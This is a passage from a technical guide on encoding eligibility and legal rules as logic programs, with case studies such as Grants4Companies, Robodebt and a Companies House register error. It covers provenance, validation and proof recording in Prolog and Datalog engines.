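Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. Anyone can confirm that the rows cover all eight and never overlap, which is much harder to check in a list of rules. But the table needs the number of employees as an input. An agency can't use it to work out that Alma controls Corda through Birk, because a chain of ownership can have any length. For this scheme, an agency might sensibly use a table to decide the outcome and logic rules to determine control.

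### Grants4Companies in Austria

Austria's finance ministry has run a service of this kind since November 2022. Grants4Companies recommends grants to businesses that log in to the government's business portal. If the business consents, the service fetches its location, legal form and line of work from public registers. It then lists the grants whose conditions the business meets, those whose conditions it doesn't meet, and those for which data is missing. Lellmann, Marek and Triska (2024), in *Grants4Companies*, report 45 grants, all encoded by hand, and about 50 visits a month. More than 600,000 businesses are registered on the portal, so very few had used the service.

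The live service runs on Java, which the ministry chose to fit its other systems. A separate prototype includes a reasoning engine written in Scryer Prolog, whose code is public. The engine uses no company data and reasons only about the grants. It can show that a set of conditions contradicts itself, usually because someone has encoded it wrongly. It can also prove that the conditions of one grant imply those of another. For example, any business that qualifies for a Styrian subsidy for consulting costs in restaurants and hotels also meets the encoded conditions of a Styrian sustainability grant. In 2024 the engine was still a proof of concept.

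The encoders followed much of the procedure above. They keep the rules in Git, which stores every past version, and place the official wording between the lines of code. They found that many grants require the applicant to be a small or medium-sized enterprise, a term that Austria's federal government, the EU and the Austrian research funding agency each define differently. The system therefore has three definitions, and each grant uses the one that applies to it.

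A business can match a grant and still not get the money. For an energy-efficiency grant in the city of Villach, the code checks only the applicant's type and location. It leaves out the requirement to apply within eight months of the work, because the registers don't record the date of the work. That is reasonable for a service that only makes suggestions. An agency that decided applications this way would need a person to check the remaining conditions.

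### Searching for a defect in the law

Decided cases cover only disputes that reached a court, but a logic program can also generate new situations and search them for results that nobody wanted. Morris tried this at the University of Alberta with a Canadian copyright case.

Kraft Canada had the exclusive Canadian licence for the Toblerone logo, and its European parent companies owned the copyright. Kraft sued another firm, Euro-Excellence, for buying Toblerone bars in Europe and selling them in Canada. Under the Copyright Act, such an import infringes copyright if the maker would have infringed it by producing the goods in Canada. The makers of the bars were the copyright owners, and five of the nine Supreme Court judges held in 2007 that an exclusive licensee can't sue the owner for infringement, so Kraft had no remedy.

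Morris treated this as a defect in the legislation and described it in general terms, as an infringement for which the rights holder can't sue. He encoded the relevant rules in the logic language ErgoAI, without the facts of the Kraft case. The program then generated every way companies could fill the roles of owner, manufacturer, seller, licensor and licensee, with the goods made in Canada or abroad. There are 104 such scenarios, since one company can have several roles.

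In about 30 seconds, the program found the defect in three scenarios. One was Kraft's. In another, the owner buys the goods from a foreign manufacturer and itself sells them in Canada. In the third, the owner sells its own work in Canada, wherever the work was made, so the gap doesn't depend on imports. Morris had not known about the last two.

A search of scenarios in which the owner had transferred the copyright, with no licence involved, found no defects. Morris abandoned a larger search, with both a licence and a transfer, after several hours. He put the number of scenarios at 8,280 and suspected an error in his code. That number looks wrong, because his formula gives 1,754 for the seven roles in these scenarios and 8,280 for eight.

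Morris already knew about the defect when he encoded the law. He followed one judge's explanation of the law in the Kraft case and chose which rules to include by working backwards from the defect. He also assumed, without arguing for it, that Parliament hadn't intended the result. Still, a drafter could look for "an infringement with no remedy" in any bill. Similarly, the grant agency could search for groups that are too large to qualify but have a subsidiary that qualifies, and it would find Alma and Birk.

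### Robodebt: a rule that ran correctly and misstated the law

Australia pays social security benefits by the fortnight, and the law ties the amount to what a person earned in that fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the federal government looked for overpayments by taking a person's income from tax office records, spreading it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and comparing the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. If they didn't provide enough information, the government declared a debt and could collect it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

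A person who earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13 earns 26,000 dollars in the year. Averaging gives an income of 26,000 / 26 = 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200. The person claims only while out of work and correctly receives 13 × 600 = 7,800 dollars. With an income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight, the benefit would have been 600 − 400 = 200 dollars, or 2,600 dollars over the 13 fortnights. The system therefore reports a debt of 7,800 − 2,600 = 5,200 dollars, although the person owes nothing.

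The errors don't cancel out over the year. Averaging also understates the person's income while they were working, but they claimed no benefit then, so no underpayment offsets the debt. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that the method assumes steady earnings all year. This is a poor assumption for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

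The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Beach, a federal judge, also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change, and it didn't mention averaging. By contrast, Witt and colleagues, whose article appeared a month before the Commission reported, attribute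 the failure to legal errors "inadvertently encoded in the system".

The Commission found that the minister, Scott Morrison, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled", a finding he rejected. It concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it ended. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Albanese, quoted the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission made 57 recommendations.

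A class action ended in June 2021 with a settlement of about 112 million dollars, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The Commission then published thousands of documents, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. Two members of the class action sought to appeal in September 2024, and the parties agreed on a new settlement in 2025.

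Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to 548.5 million dollars more, of which 475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People can choose a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars, depending on their category, or an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the administrator expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start making the individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

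Robodebt was not a logic program, but its central rule is easy to write as one:

```
% What the scheme did
income(P, F, A) :- annual_income(P, Y, T), in_year(F, Y), A = T / 26.

% What the law required
income(P, F, A) :- earned(P, F, A).
```

With a complete reasoning trail, a person who received a debt could have seen that the system had assigned them an income of 1,000 dollars in a fortnight when they had no job, and that this figure was their annual income from tax records divided by 26. An auditor could have searched the trails for every debt that used the averaging rule. The settlement administrator now has to sort claimants by whether their debts rested on averaging wholly, partly or only at first, and could do much of this with a database query if the trails existed.

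But nothing in the proof would have shown that the rule was unlawful. Each step follows from the one before, and a replay would produce the same 5,200 dollars. Someone had to compare the rule with the statute to see the error. An honest note of the legal basis beside the rule would have made that comparison easier, but the officials who told Cabinet that nothing would change could have written the same thing in the note.

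Testing on decided cases would have been harder to get around. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, so the rule would have failed any tests that included those decisions. But the government knew of the decisions and kept the scheme running, so the tests would have mattered only if someone had the power to stop the system when it failed them.

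## Building the knowledge graph and recording where facts came from

Robodebt failed because its rule was wrong. A correct rule can also give the wrong result if one of its facts is wrong. The grant agency gets most of its facts from other offices, each of which keeps data for its own purposes and in its own format.

### Mapping the sources to shared terms

Someone first has to map each column of each source to a term in the graph. A mistake in this mapping can change the outcome of a case. The grant rules compare a percentage with 50, but a register may store 60% as 0.6. If the mapping copies such fractions unchanged, Alma appears to own 0.6% of Birk and 0.3% of Corda. It therefore appears to control neither company and to qualify for the grant with 20 employees. For documents such as shareholder agreements, a person or a language model must first extract the facts from the text.

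The Bank of Italy had to extend its ownership graph because banking rules presume that some parties act together, such as a company and its managers, or members of a family. In *Knowledge Graphs & Reasoning in Concert*, Bellomarini, Brandetti and colleagues explain how they chose the new terms. They store every role with its name and use a rule to pick out the managers. A relation for management roles alone would have satisfied the regulation, but analysing other roles later would have meant changing the graph and the rules that use it. For families, they store couples and parents but not siblings or grandparents, because a rule can derive those and storing them as well would risk duplicates and contradictions.

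The grant agency should also ignore any "parent company" column in the register. The registrar may define a parent company differently from the grant scheme, and the control rules can derive control from the shareholdings anyway.

### Two companies called Birk

The agency also has to decide when two records refer to the same company. Suppose we change the original case so that two unrelated companies, with registration numbers 1042 and 7716, are both named Birk. Alma owns 60% of number 1042. Number 7716 owns 25% of Corda, but Corda's shareholder list gives only the name "Birk". The program that loads the list looks up that name, finds number 1042 and records the 25% stake under that number.

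Alma has only a 30% share of Corda, so its group has 38 employees and it should get the grant. But the engine derives a 55% share and concludes that Alma controls Corda, that the group has 53 employees and that the grant should be refused. The proof is identical to the one in the original case, where the refusal was right. As with Robodebt, an auditor who checks only the reasoning will not find the mistake.

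A mistake of this kind ruined Taylor & Sons Ltd, a steel fabricator in South Wales (Edis, 2015, *Sebry v Companies House*). On 28 January 2009 the High Court ordered the winding up of an unrelated Manchester company, Taylor & Son Ltd, but the order gave no registration number. An examiner at Companies House, which keeps the company register, searched for the name and, on 20 February, entered the order against Taylor & Sons. He had some 33 years of experience and processed about 200 documents that day. A written policy from 2003 told examiners to reject orders without a number, but managers had never enforced it, and he thought that between 40% and 60% of winding-up documents arrived without one. The official receiver's staff had confused the same two companies three weeks earlier.

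The company's accountant noticed the entry on the next working day, and Companies House removed it, but word still spread. Suppliers and the bank refused credit, and the company went into administration in April. Judge Edis held that Companies House had owed the company a duty of care and that the error had caused its collapse. According to BBC News' *Appeal in £8.8m Companies House spelling mistake case* (2016), another judge later gave permission to appeal.

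The obvious precaution is to match companies by registration number and send any record without one to a person. Vadalog, the Bank of Italy's engine, supports rules for inferring that two identifiers refer to the same thing, so an agency could write one for companies with the same number. OWL expresses this with the `owl:sameAs` relation. Using it makes a strong claim, because everything true of one thing then becomes true of the other.

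*Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (Chethan, 2026) uses 81 such links, all curated by hand, to join simulated data from 11 factory systems. One link equates a temperature sensor with the general type "temperature". If a second sensor had the same link, an engine that applied OWL's definition would conclude that the two were the same sensor. Making links by hand is also impractical for millions of records, so at that scale Chethan expects software to score likely matches and people to confirm the critical ones.

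### When sources disagree

Even when everyone agrees which Birk is meant, the register may list Birk's share of Corda as 25% while Alma's application form lists it as 20%. The agency can't load both figures, because the grant program would treat them as separate holdings and add them, giving Alma 30 + 25 + 20 = 75%.

The agency therefore needs a rule for deciding which source to follow, for example that the register prevails unless the applicant produces a signed share transfer. It should also keep the rejected claim, because Alma may dispute the choice. According to W3C, RDF 1.2 allows a graph to describe a statement without asserting it, even if it contradicts another statement. If Alma's form names a company called Egil as the new owner of the shares, the graph can record that Alma made this claim without treating Egil as an owner.

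### Attaching a source to a single fact

The easiest way to record sources in RDF is to use named graphs, which are sets of triples with their own identifiers. The agency can put a whole register extract into one named graph and attach the source and date to its identifier. This becomes awkward when a clerk corrects a single shareholding by hand, because that fact then has a different source from the rest.

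RDF 1.2 can also annotate individual statements. The extra node that carried the 60% for Alma's stake in Birk can carry a source and a date as well. For the vocabulary, the agency can use W3C's *PROV-O* (2013), which describes the history of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a file or a record. An activity uses entities and produces new ones, and an agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. The record for "Birk owns 25% of Corda" could look like this:

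```
:birk :owns :corda .

:record7 a prov:Entity ;
    rdf:reifies <<( :birk :owns :corda )>> ;
    :percent 25 ;
    :heldFrom "2023-06-01"^^xsd:date ;
    prov:generatedAtTime "2026-02-02T02:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
    prov:wasGeneratedBy :load12 ;
    prov:hadPrimarySource :extract12 .

:load12 a prov:Activity ;
    prov:used :extract12, :mapping4 ;
    prov:wasAssociatedWith :loader .

:loader a prov:SoftwareAgent ;
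    prov:actedOnBehalfOf :grant_agency .

:extract12 a prov:Entity ;
    prov:wasAttributedTo :registrar .

:registrar a prov:Organization .
```

The first line asserts that Birk owns part of Corda. The node `:record7` represents the record of that fact and holds the percentage and the date Birk acquired the shares. `rdf:reifies` connects the node to the triple. The other lines show that a program acting for the agency loaded the record on 2 February 2026 from an extract the registrar supplied. They also give the version of the mapping, so if version 4 turns out to confuse fractions with percentages, the agency can find every record it affected.

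An auditor who wants to know the source of the claim can ask in SPARQL, the query language for RDF:

```
SELECT ?source {
  ?record rdf:reifies <<( :birk :owns :corda )>> ;
          prov:hadPrimarySource ?source .
}
```

*Triple terms and reification in SPARQL* (Champin, Franconi and colleagues, 2025) uses a query of this form to find people with a given job title, together with the authority for each claim.

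Such detail takes up space. Software that can't read the double brackets needs the fallback in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Interoperability*, which adds four triples to spell out the annotated statement. Chethan estimated that provenance for every triple would make the factory graph about four times as large, and so recorded one source for each entity. One source per entity wouldn't work for the grant agency, because Birk's shareholdings and staff number come from different registers.

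### When a fact held and when the system learned it

The record contains two dates. Birk has held the shares since June 2023, but this fact entered the database only in February 2026. In database terminology, a fact's valid time is the period when it is true in the world, and its transaction time is the period when the database contains it.

Suppose that Birk sells a fifth of its stake on 3 March 2026, which leaves it with 20% of Corda. The agency refuses Alma's application on 16 March. The next register extract arrives on 30 March and includes the sale. The loader should not overwrite the old record. It should mark it as superseded, with `prov:invalidatedAtTime`, and add two new ones:

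| Birk's share of Corda | Held in the world | Current in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | From 1 June 2023, no known end | 2 February to 30 March 2026 |
| 25% | 1 June 2023 to 3 March 2026 | From 30 March 2026 |
| 20% | From 3 March 2026 | From 30 March 2026 |

Each period includes its first day but not its last, so the table gives only one current percentage for 3 March.

An auditor examines the refusal in June. Chethan defines a function for such cases, State(*e*, *v*, *t*), which returns the version of *e* that was valid at time *v* according to what the system had recorded at time *t*. For Birk's holding:

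- State(holding, 16 March, 16 March) = 25%
- State(holding, 16 March, today) = 20%

The engine applied the rules correctly to the 25% figure the agency had, which led to a refusal. With 20%, Alma's total is exactly 50%, so Alma doesn't control Corda and therefore qualifies. If the scheme tests control on the day of the decision, the agency should reverse the refusal.

If the system kept only the world dates, the auditor would find 20% for 16 March and could not reproduce the refusal, so the engine would seem to have malfunctioned. If the system kept only its own dates, the auditor could reproduce the refusal but couldn't tell whether it was wrong. The same 30 March entry could have recorded a sale on 20 March, in which case Alma would still have controlled Corda on the day of the decision.

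This is easy to get wrong. Chethan's most elaborate query is supposed to show the evidence as it stood when someone made a decision, but it filters only by valid time. If someone ran it on Alma's case in June, it would return the 20% that nobody at the agency knew about in March.

The register entry for Taylor & Sons is an extreme case because from 20 to 23 February 2009 it showed a liquidation that never happened. According to Edis, Companies House staff corrected the entry by removing the order from the system's log, which restored the earlier state. A lender that refused credit over that weekend and kept only the latest copy of the register could not later have shown why it did so.

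### What validation can catch

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is W3C's standard for checking RDF data. The agency writes "shapes", which are descriptions of what the data should look like, and a program called a validator lists every node that doesn't conform. The current standard dates from 2017. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), still a working draft in August, adds checks on annotated statements, so the agency can refuse any shareholding without a percentage and a source:

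```
:CompanyShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass :Company ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path :owns ;
        sh:class :Company ;
        sh:reifierShape :RecordShape ;
        sh:reificationRequired true ] .

:RecordShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path :percent ;
        sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ;
        sh:minExclusive 0 ; sh:maxInclusive 100 ] ;
    sh:property [
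        sh:path prov:hadPrimarySource ;
        sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

With these shapes, the validator reports a record that has no percentage, two percentages, a share of 250% or the words "a quarter" instead of a number. It also reports a shareholding that has no record.

The line `sh:class :Company` makes the validator also report the car park that someone entered among Alma's holdings. The ontology alone would have classified the car park as a company. But W3C allows a validator to work on data that already includes derived statements, so if the engine has applied the ontology first, the car park counts as a company and passes.

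A false statement in the right format also passes. The validator can't detect that Birk owns 20% rather than 25%, or that the shares belong to another Birk. Limiting each company to one registration number would expose some wrong merges, because the merged company would have two. This limit would not help with Corda's shareholder list, which gives no registration numbers, and it would not have stopped the order against Taylor & Son. A shape also can't detect a tax debt that nobody recorded. Most firms have no tax debt, so the agency can't require every firm's record to include one.

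### Tracing a faulty fact to its source and its effects

Tracing a faulty record to whoever introduced it takes both a validation report, which identifies the fault, and provenance, which identifies the source. Chethan, who works for Siemens' industrial software division, joined the two. Both use the same identifier for a given thing, so a query can start from whatever failed a check and use its provenance to find the import that loaded it, including the source system and the time. Another query searches a log that links each decision to its evidence and returns the decisions whose evidence failed a check. At the grant agency, such queries could trace a share of 250% to one register extract and list the applications that the agency had decided with it.

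The test was small, with 11 simulated factory systems producing 329 entities such as work orders, sensors and alarms. The paper gives the size of the graph as 8,743 triples in some places and 6,582 in others. Chethan estimates that real factories have a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, and it is messier. Validation, provenance and date tracking together added about half a second to a processing cycle of roughly 250 seconds, but this may not hold at larger scale.

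The query for decisions that relied on invalid data found none. Chethan takes this as confirmation that the system checks evidence before it records a decision. But nobody had planted a bad decision, so the test doesn't show that the query would find one. In another experiment, Chethan removed validation, provenance, dates and the decision log one at a time, and three of the six test queries failed each time. The design guaranteed this result, because each query needs two of the four components and the six queries cover every possible pair, so exactly three queries need each component.

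A more serious weakness is that the system redirects an entity's provenance link to the latest import whenever the entity changes. If a February import introduced an error and a March import changed something else about the same company, the query would return the March import. The agency can avoid this by keeping a separate provenance record for every version of every fact, as in the table of Birk's holdings, though this makes the graph larger.

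Validation can't catch a faulty fact that is well formed, but a complaint can reveal it. Once Alma's owner points out that the wrong Birk is in the file, the agency can look up the record and find every decision that used it. To undo the merge, the agency must also have kept the name as it appeared in Corda's shareholder list and a record of who or what matched it to number 1042. Without these, nobody can tell which of Birk's facts belong to the other company.

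The search covers only the agency's own decisions. Companies House corrected its online register the day it learned of the mistake, but staff had to manually correct the records already sent to subscribers, according to *Philip Sebry v Companies House, the Registrar of Companies*, a summary by XXIV, a set of London barristers.

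## Deriving a conclusion and keeping its proof

The engine derives a decision from the facts and rules. A Prolog engine works through a proof as it searches, whereas a Datalog engine normally keeps only its conclusions, so the two need different techniques for keeping a proof.

### Searching backwards in Prolog

The full control rules would send plain Prolog into an endless loop, but a cut-down version is enough to show how it searches:

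```
controls(X, Y) :- owns(X, Y, S), S > 50.
controls(X, Y) :- owns(X, Y, S1), owns(X, Z, S2), S2 > 50,
                  owns(Z, Y, S3), S1 + S3 > 50.
```

The first rule covers direct majorities. The second adds a firm's own stake to that of one majority-owned subsidiary. The agency couldn't rely on these rules, because they miss longer chains, but they do cover Alma and Corda. Given the goal `controls(alma, corda)`, the engine proceeds as follows:

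1. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the goal. The first rule matches when X is `alma` and Y is `corda`. Logicians call this matching unification.
2. It replaces the goal with the rule's conditions, `owns(alma, corda, S)` and `S > 50`.
3. The first condition matches the recorded 30% stake, so S is 30. The second condition is now `30 > 50`, which fails.
4. The engine backtracks. It undoes the choice of 30 and looks for another record of Alma's stake in Corda. It finds none, so it drops the first rule and turns to the second.
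5. The goal becomes the five conditions of the second rule. S1 is 30. Alma's 60% of Birk makes Z `birk` and passes the test for a majority. Birk's 25% of Corda makes S3 25, and 30 + 25 is more than 50. No conditions remain, so the answer is yes.

If the program listed Alma's stake in Corda before its stake in Birk, the engine would first try Corda as the subsidiary, fail because 30 is not a majority, and backtrack to Birk. It would reach the same answer after a slightly longer search.

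### A program that returns the proof

Prolog replies to this goal with a bare "true". But a Prolog program can read the rules of another, so a few lines are enough to repeat the search and write down each step. Programmers call this a meta-interpreter:

```
prove(true, true) :- !.
prove((A, B), (PA, PB)) :- !, prove(A, PA), prove(B, PB).
prove(X > Y, checked(X > Y)) :- !, X > Y.
prove(A, because(A, P)) :- clause(A, Body), prove(Body, P).
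```

The last line does most of the work. `clause` fetches a rule whose conclusion matches A, and `prove` then works on the rule's conditions. For a recorded fact the conditions are simply `true`, which the first line accepts. The second line splits a list of conditions, and the third carries out comparisons. An exclamation mark stops Prolog from trying the later lines once one applies. (Some Prolog systems require a declaration before `clause` can read a program's rules.) The query `prove(controls(alma, corda), P)` returns:

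```
P = because(controls(alma, corda),
      ( because(owns(alma, corda, 30), true),
        because(owns(alma, birk, 60), true),
        checked(60 > 50),
        because(owns(birk, corda, 25), true),
        checked(30 + 25 > 50) ))
```

These are the steps that led to the answer. They do not include the failed attempt with the first rule. The meta-interpreter would need extra lines to handle negation and running totals.

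If a conclusion has several proofs, Prolog returns the first one it finds, which may be long. Zhao, Subotić and Scholz note in *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019) that backward search yields a proof as a by-product but doesn't guarantee the shortest one.

### Alma's refusal, round by round

A Datalog engine can run the full control rules. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways practical engines refine the basic method of repeating every rule. First, the engine sorts the relations into layers, called strata, and finishes each layer before it starts the next. `holds` and `controls` depend on each other, so they share a layer, and the headcount goes in a later one. Second, within a layer, the engine applies a rule only where at least one condition matches a new fact from the previous round, which avoids repeating work.

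| Round | New conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alma commands 60% of Birk and 30% of Corda; Birk commands 25% of Corda | The three recorded shareholdings |
| 2 | Alma controls Birk | 60 > 50 |
| 3 | Alma commands 25% of Corda through Birk | Alma controls Birk, and Birk owns 25% of Corda |
| 4 | Alma controls Corda | 30 + 25 = 55, and 55 > 50 |
| 5 | None, so the layer is finished | Corda owns no shares |
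| 6 | Alma's group is Alma, Birk and Corda | Alma controls the other two |
| 7 | The headcount is 53 | 20 + 18 + 15 |
| 8 | Alma is ineligible | 53 ≥ 50 |

Read from the last round back to the recorded facts, the same steps form the proof tree. Stars mark the recorded facts:

```
ineligible(alma)                              53 >= 50
└─ headcount(alma, 53)                        20 + 18 + 15
   ├─ group(alma, alma)
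   │  └─ employees(alma, 20) *
   ├─ employees(alma, 20) *
   ├─ group(alma, birk)
   │  └─ controls(alma, birk)                 60 > 50
   │     └─ holds(alma, birk, birk, 60)
   │        └─ owns(alma, birk, 60) *
   ├─ employees(birk, 18) *
   ├─ group(alma, corda)
   │  └─ controls(alma, corda)                30 + 25 > 50
   │     ├─ holds(alma, corda, corda, 30)
   │     │  └─ owns(alma, corda, 30) *
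   │     └─ holds(alma, birk, corda, 25)
   │        ├─ controls(alma, birk)           60 > 50
   │        │  └─ holds(alma, birk, birk, 60)
   │        │     └─ owns(alma, birk, 60) *
   │        └─ owns(birk, corda, 25) *
   └─ employees(corda, 15) *
```

The tree has eight starred tips but only six different facts, because two of them appear twice. The proof that Alma controls Birk also appears twice, once to count Birk's staff and once to include Birk's stake in Corda. A program can store this proof once and link to it from both places, which turns the tree into a graph. The saving is small here, but *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* (Ivliev, Krötzsch and Marx, 2026) gives an example in which the tree grows exponentially while the graph stays small.

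Vadalog, the Bank of Italy's engine, also works forwards, using a procedure called the chase, which adds facts until every rule holds. The chase can introduce things that nobody has recorded. In an example from Baldazzi and colleagues, a rule opens an investigation into anyone who owns more than 30% of a failed financial firm. The data contains no such investigation, so the engine creates a placeholder for one. Another rule merges the placeholders when two people under investigation are major owners of the same firm. Rules that create new things can trigger one another forever, so Vadalog's core language restricts how programmers may combine them. A placeholder in a proof has no source document, so the audit trail has to point to the rule that created it.

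### Which facts a conclusion depends on

An auditor who learns that a fact is wrong needs to know whether a conclusion still holds without it. The simplest record to keep is the set of all recorded facts that contributed to the conclusion. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) calls this set the conclusion's why-provenance. For Alma's refusal, it consists of the six starred facts in the tree.

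Such a set can mislead when a conclusion has more than one proof. Suppose the agency also asks whether Alma has any ownership link to Corda, however small:

```
linked(X, Y) :- owns(X, Y, S).
linked(X, Y) :- owns(X, Z, S), linked(Z, Y).
```

Let *p* stand for Alma's stake in Birk, *q* for Alma's stake in Corda and *r* for Birk's stake in Corda. The why-provenance of the link is {*p*, *q*, *r*}. If *r* turns out to be wrong, someone reading this set might doubt the link, even though Alma's direct stake, *q*, is enough to prove it.

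Green and colleagues therefore record how the facts combine. They multiply the facts that one proof uses together and add up the alternative proofs. The result is the provenance polynomial of a conclusion *c*:

```
P(c) = sum, over all proofs of c, of the product of the facts at the proof's tips
```

For the link between Alma and Corda, the polynomial is P = *q* + *pr*. To withdraw a fact, the auditor replaces its letter with 0 and the others with 1. Without *r*, the value is 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the link still follows. Without *q* and *r*, the value is 0, so the link no longer follows. Replacing every letter with 1 gives the number of proofs, which is 2.

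A fact that one proof uses twice appears squared in the polynomial. In an example from Green and colleagues, two answers have the same why-provenance, {*r*, *s*}, but their polynomials are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. Each answer has three proofs. Removing *r* eliminates all three proofs of the first answer but leaves two proofs of the second.

The same polynomial also works with other kinds of values, as long as they form a commutative semiring, which means that their addition and multiplication obey the usual laws (subtraction isn't needed). *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) gives the example of route lengths. If "multiplying" means adding the lengths along a route and "adding" means taking the smaller of two totals, the polynomial gives the length of the shortest route.

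Authors use these terms differently, which matters when comparing software. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) uses "lineage" for the single set of all contributing facts and "why-provenance" for a list with a separate set of facts for each alternative derivation. The why-provenance of Alma's link is then {*q*} and {*p*, *r*}.

Circular shareholdings can give a link infinitely many proofs. If Corda owned a few shares in Birk, for example, the engine could go from Birk to Corda and back any number of times before stopping at Corda. Green and colleagues extend the polynomials to infinite sums for such cases. An auditor who only wants to know whether the link still holds can ignore the longer proofs, because each one needs every fact that the direct proof needs.

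### Why 30% plus 25% needs something more

A provenance polynomial doesn't record amounts. Alma controls Corda because of all three shareholdings together, so the natural polynomial is a product of *p*, *q* and *r*. It correctly shows that Alma loses control if any one shareholding is removed. But it would be the same if Alma owned 45% of Corda and Birk 40%, and it doesn't give the total that remains when a shareholding is removed.

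*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) solves this by pairing each amount with its own provenance, using a construction called the tensor product, written ⊗. Alma's total in Corda becomes:

```
q ⊗ 30  +  pr ⊗ 25
```

The 30 counts if *q* holds, and the 25 counts if *p* and *r* both hold, since Alma commands Birk's stake only by controlling Birk. The total is 55 if every fact holds and 30 if only *r* fails. The comparison with 50 has to stay in the expression until someone settles which facts hold, so expressions get long when one sum feeds into another, as in the grant program.

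For a single grant file, it is much easier to correct the fact and rerun the rules. The polynomials are more useful to an auditor who wants to try many combinations of doubtful facts without rerunning the rules for each one.

### More proofs than anyone could read

Suppose a company owns shares in two others, both of which own shares in a fourth, and that this pattern repeats 20 times, with each fourth company starting the next repeat. The structure contains only 61 companies and 80 shareholdings. But a path from the first company to the last can take either branch at each stage, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to prove that the two are linked. The polynomial would fit on a page if written as a product of 20 brackets, one per stage, but would have more than a million terms if multiplied out.

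*The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) uses SAT solvers, programs that search for ways to satisfy a logical formula, to compute the sets of facts behind a conclusion. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2026) proposes returning a few explanations that differ as much as possible, because a user may gain little from a very long list of explanations that barely differ. Choosing the best few is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, but optimisation software can handle the problem when the user asks for a small number.

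A letter to an applicant needs only one proof of the decision. If a fact in that proof turns out to be false, the decision may still be correct, because another proof may support it without that fact. The agency therefore has to use the corrected data to rerun each case that relied on the false fact.

### One proof on request

Writing out a proof for every conclusion would take a Datalog engine too much memory. Zhao and colleagues mention a small experiment in which storing the immediate premises of every fact used up to 100 times as much memory. They modified Soufflé, an engine designed for analysing software, to store only two numbers with each fact. One identifies the rule that produced it, and the other gives the height of its lowest proof tree. Recorded facts have height 0, and a derived fact's height is one more than that of its highest premise. If a later round finds a lower tree for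 the same fact, the engine replaces both numbers.

When a user asks for a proof, Soufflé searches for facts with lower heights that meet the stored rule's conditions. It repeats this for each of those facts until it reaches the recorded data. The link between Alma and Corda has height 1 through the direct stake and height 2 through Birk, so Soufflé would return the direct proof.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on an analysis of Java programs with about 850 rules and up to 26 million derived facts. On average, the extra numbers increased running time by 27% and memory use by 45%. Building a proof took less than a millisecond per node. Alma's proof has a height of seven, but some proof trees in this test were more than 300 levels high. The top 20 levels alone could contain over 15,000 nodes, so users open a few levels at a time.

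Soufflé returns a valid proof tree of the smallest possible height, but it may not be the derivation that first produced the fact. Nemo, another Datalog engine, returns the steps it actually took, which may not be the shortest. *Declarative Debugging for Datalog with Aggregation*, by Dachselt, Gerlach and colleagues, extends Nemo's proofs to cover sums and counts. Each total gets its own node, with a branch for every number that went into it. Since a total may have thousands of branches, the method also merges parts of proofs that have the same shape.

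In one test by Dachselt and colleagues, Nemo traced all 792,500 derived facts in 39 seconds. That averages about 0.05 milliseconds per fact, but Nemo reuses parts of earlier proofs, and they don't report the time for a single proof. On four of the six test sets, tracing every fact did not finish within ten minutes. Their new queries, which find every fact with a given shape of proof, took between 1 millisecond and 1.7 seconds on average, depending on the rule set. An auditor could use one to list every refusal that relied on control through a subsidiary.

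Nemo's approach is better for a reasoning trail, because the trail should show the steps that produced the decision. Soufflé's is better for a programmer who wants the quickest way to see why a surprising conclusion follows.

### When the engine rewrites the rules

With either approach, the proof can refer to rules that nobody at the agency wrote, because engines often rewrite a program into an equivalent one that runs faster. For example, the agency's rule might build ownership links by adding a company at the near end of the chain, while the engine's version adds one at the far end. Both rules produce the same links but different proof trees. A lawyer who approved the agency's rule would find the engine's version in the file, perhaps with no reference to a clause of the scheme.

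Ivliev and colleagues study how to turn an engine's proof, which uses rewritten rules, into one that uses the original rules. A simple method is to take the recorded facts that the engine's proof starts from, run the original rules on those facts alone, and note which rule produced each conclusion. This always works if the rewriting was correct, and it takes time polynomial in the size of the engine's proof. They also prove that for some programs the task is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, so a fundamentally easier general method is unlikely.

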